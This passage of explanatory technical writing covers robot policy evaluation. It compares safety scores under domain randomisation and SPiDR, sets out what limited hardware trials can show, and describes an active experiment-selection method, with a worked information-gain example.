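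Test results depend as much on the choice of score as on the choice of settings. In a drawer-opening task with shifted physics, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, both had a 99.6% success rate. But SPiDR kept within the permitted strain on the arm's joint limits in 84% of trajectories, while domain randomisation did so in none.

These simulated tests cannot show how a policy would handle unmodelled effects on a real machine, because somebody programmed every test condition. Chen and colleagues measured the delay (83 milliseconds) and command noise of a real two-armed robot, but did not run the benchmarked policies on it. Both measurements fell at the second of four severity levels in their tests, so the tests cover realistic values of delay and command noise.

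Hardware trials include unmodelled effects automatically, but they are few. SimOpt's 20 successes in 20 drawer trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Repeated trials on one robot with the same load and floor also cover only one setting, so they can show that the policy transfers to that machine but cannot be used to estimate CVaR over a fleet.

### Choosing which real trials to run

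Choosing real trials actively can make a small number of them more informative. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test several policies on many tasks. A small network predicts the distribution of outcomes for every pair of policy and task, including untried pairs, by using similarities between tasks inferred from their descriptions in words. For instance, a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange.

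Testing begins with one random task, on which every policy gets three trials. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Make ten versions of the network's predictions by randomly switching off parts of it.
2. Calculate the information gain for each pairing, which is high where the ten versions disagree.
3. Pick the pairing with the highest score (or, one time in ten, a random pairing), where

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{information gain}}{\lambda \times \text{cost of switching tasks} + 1}.$$

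4. Run three trials and retrain the network on all the results so far.

If all ten versions predict a 50% chance of success, the outcome is uncertain but the information gain is zero, because the versions agree. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the gain is 0.53 bits. With $\lambda = 1$ and a switching cost of 1, the score for that pairing is about 0.27, so a task that is already set up and offers 0.3 bits would come first.

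Using existing results from real robots and simulations, Anwar and colleagues found that the method reduced the effort needed to estimate performance across tasks. An engineer could treat payloads and floor surfaces as the tasks and give the network their physical values instead of descriptions. The selection rule would also need to change, because it gives equal weight to information about every pairing, while an estimate of CVaR depends mainly on the settings with the lowest returns.
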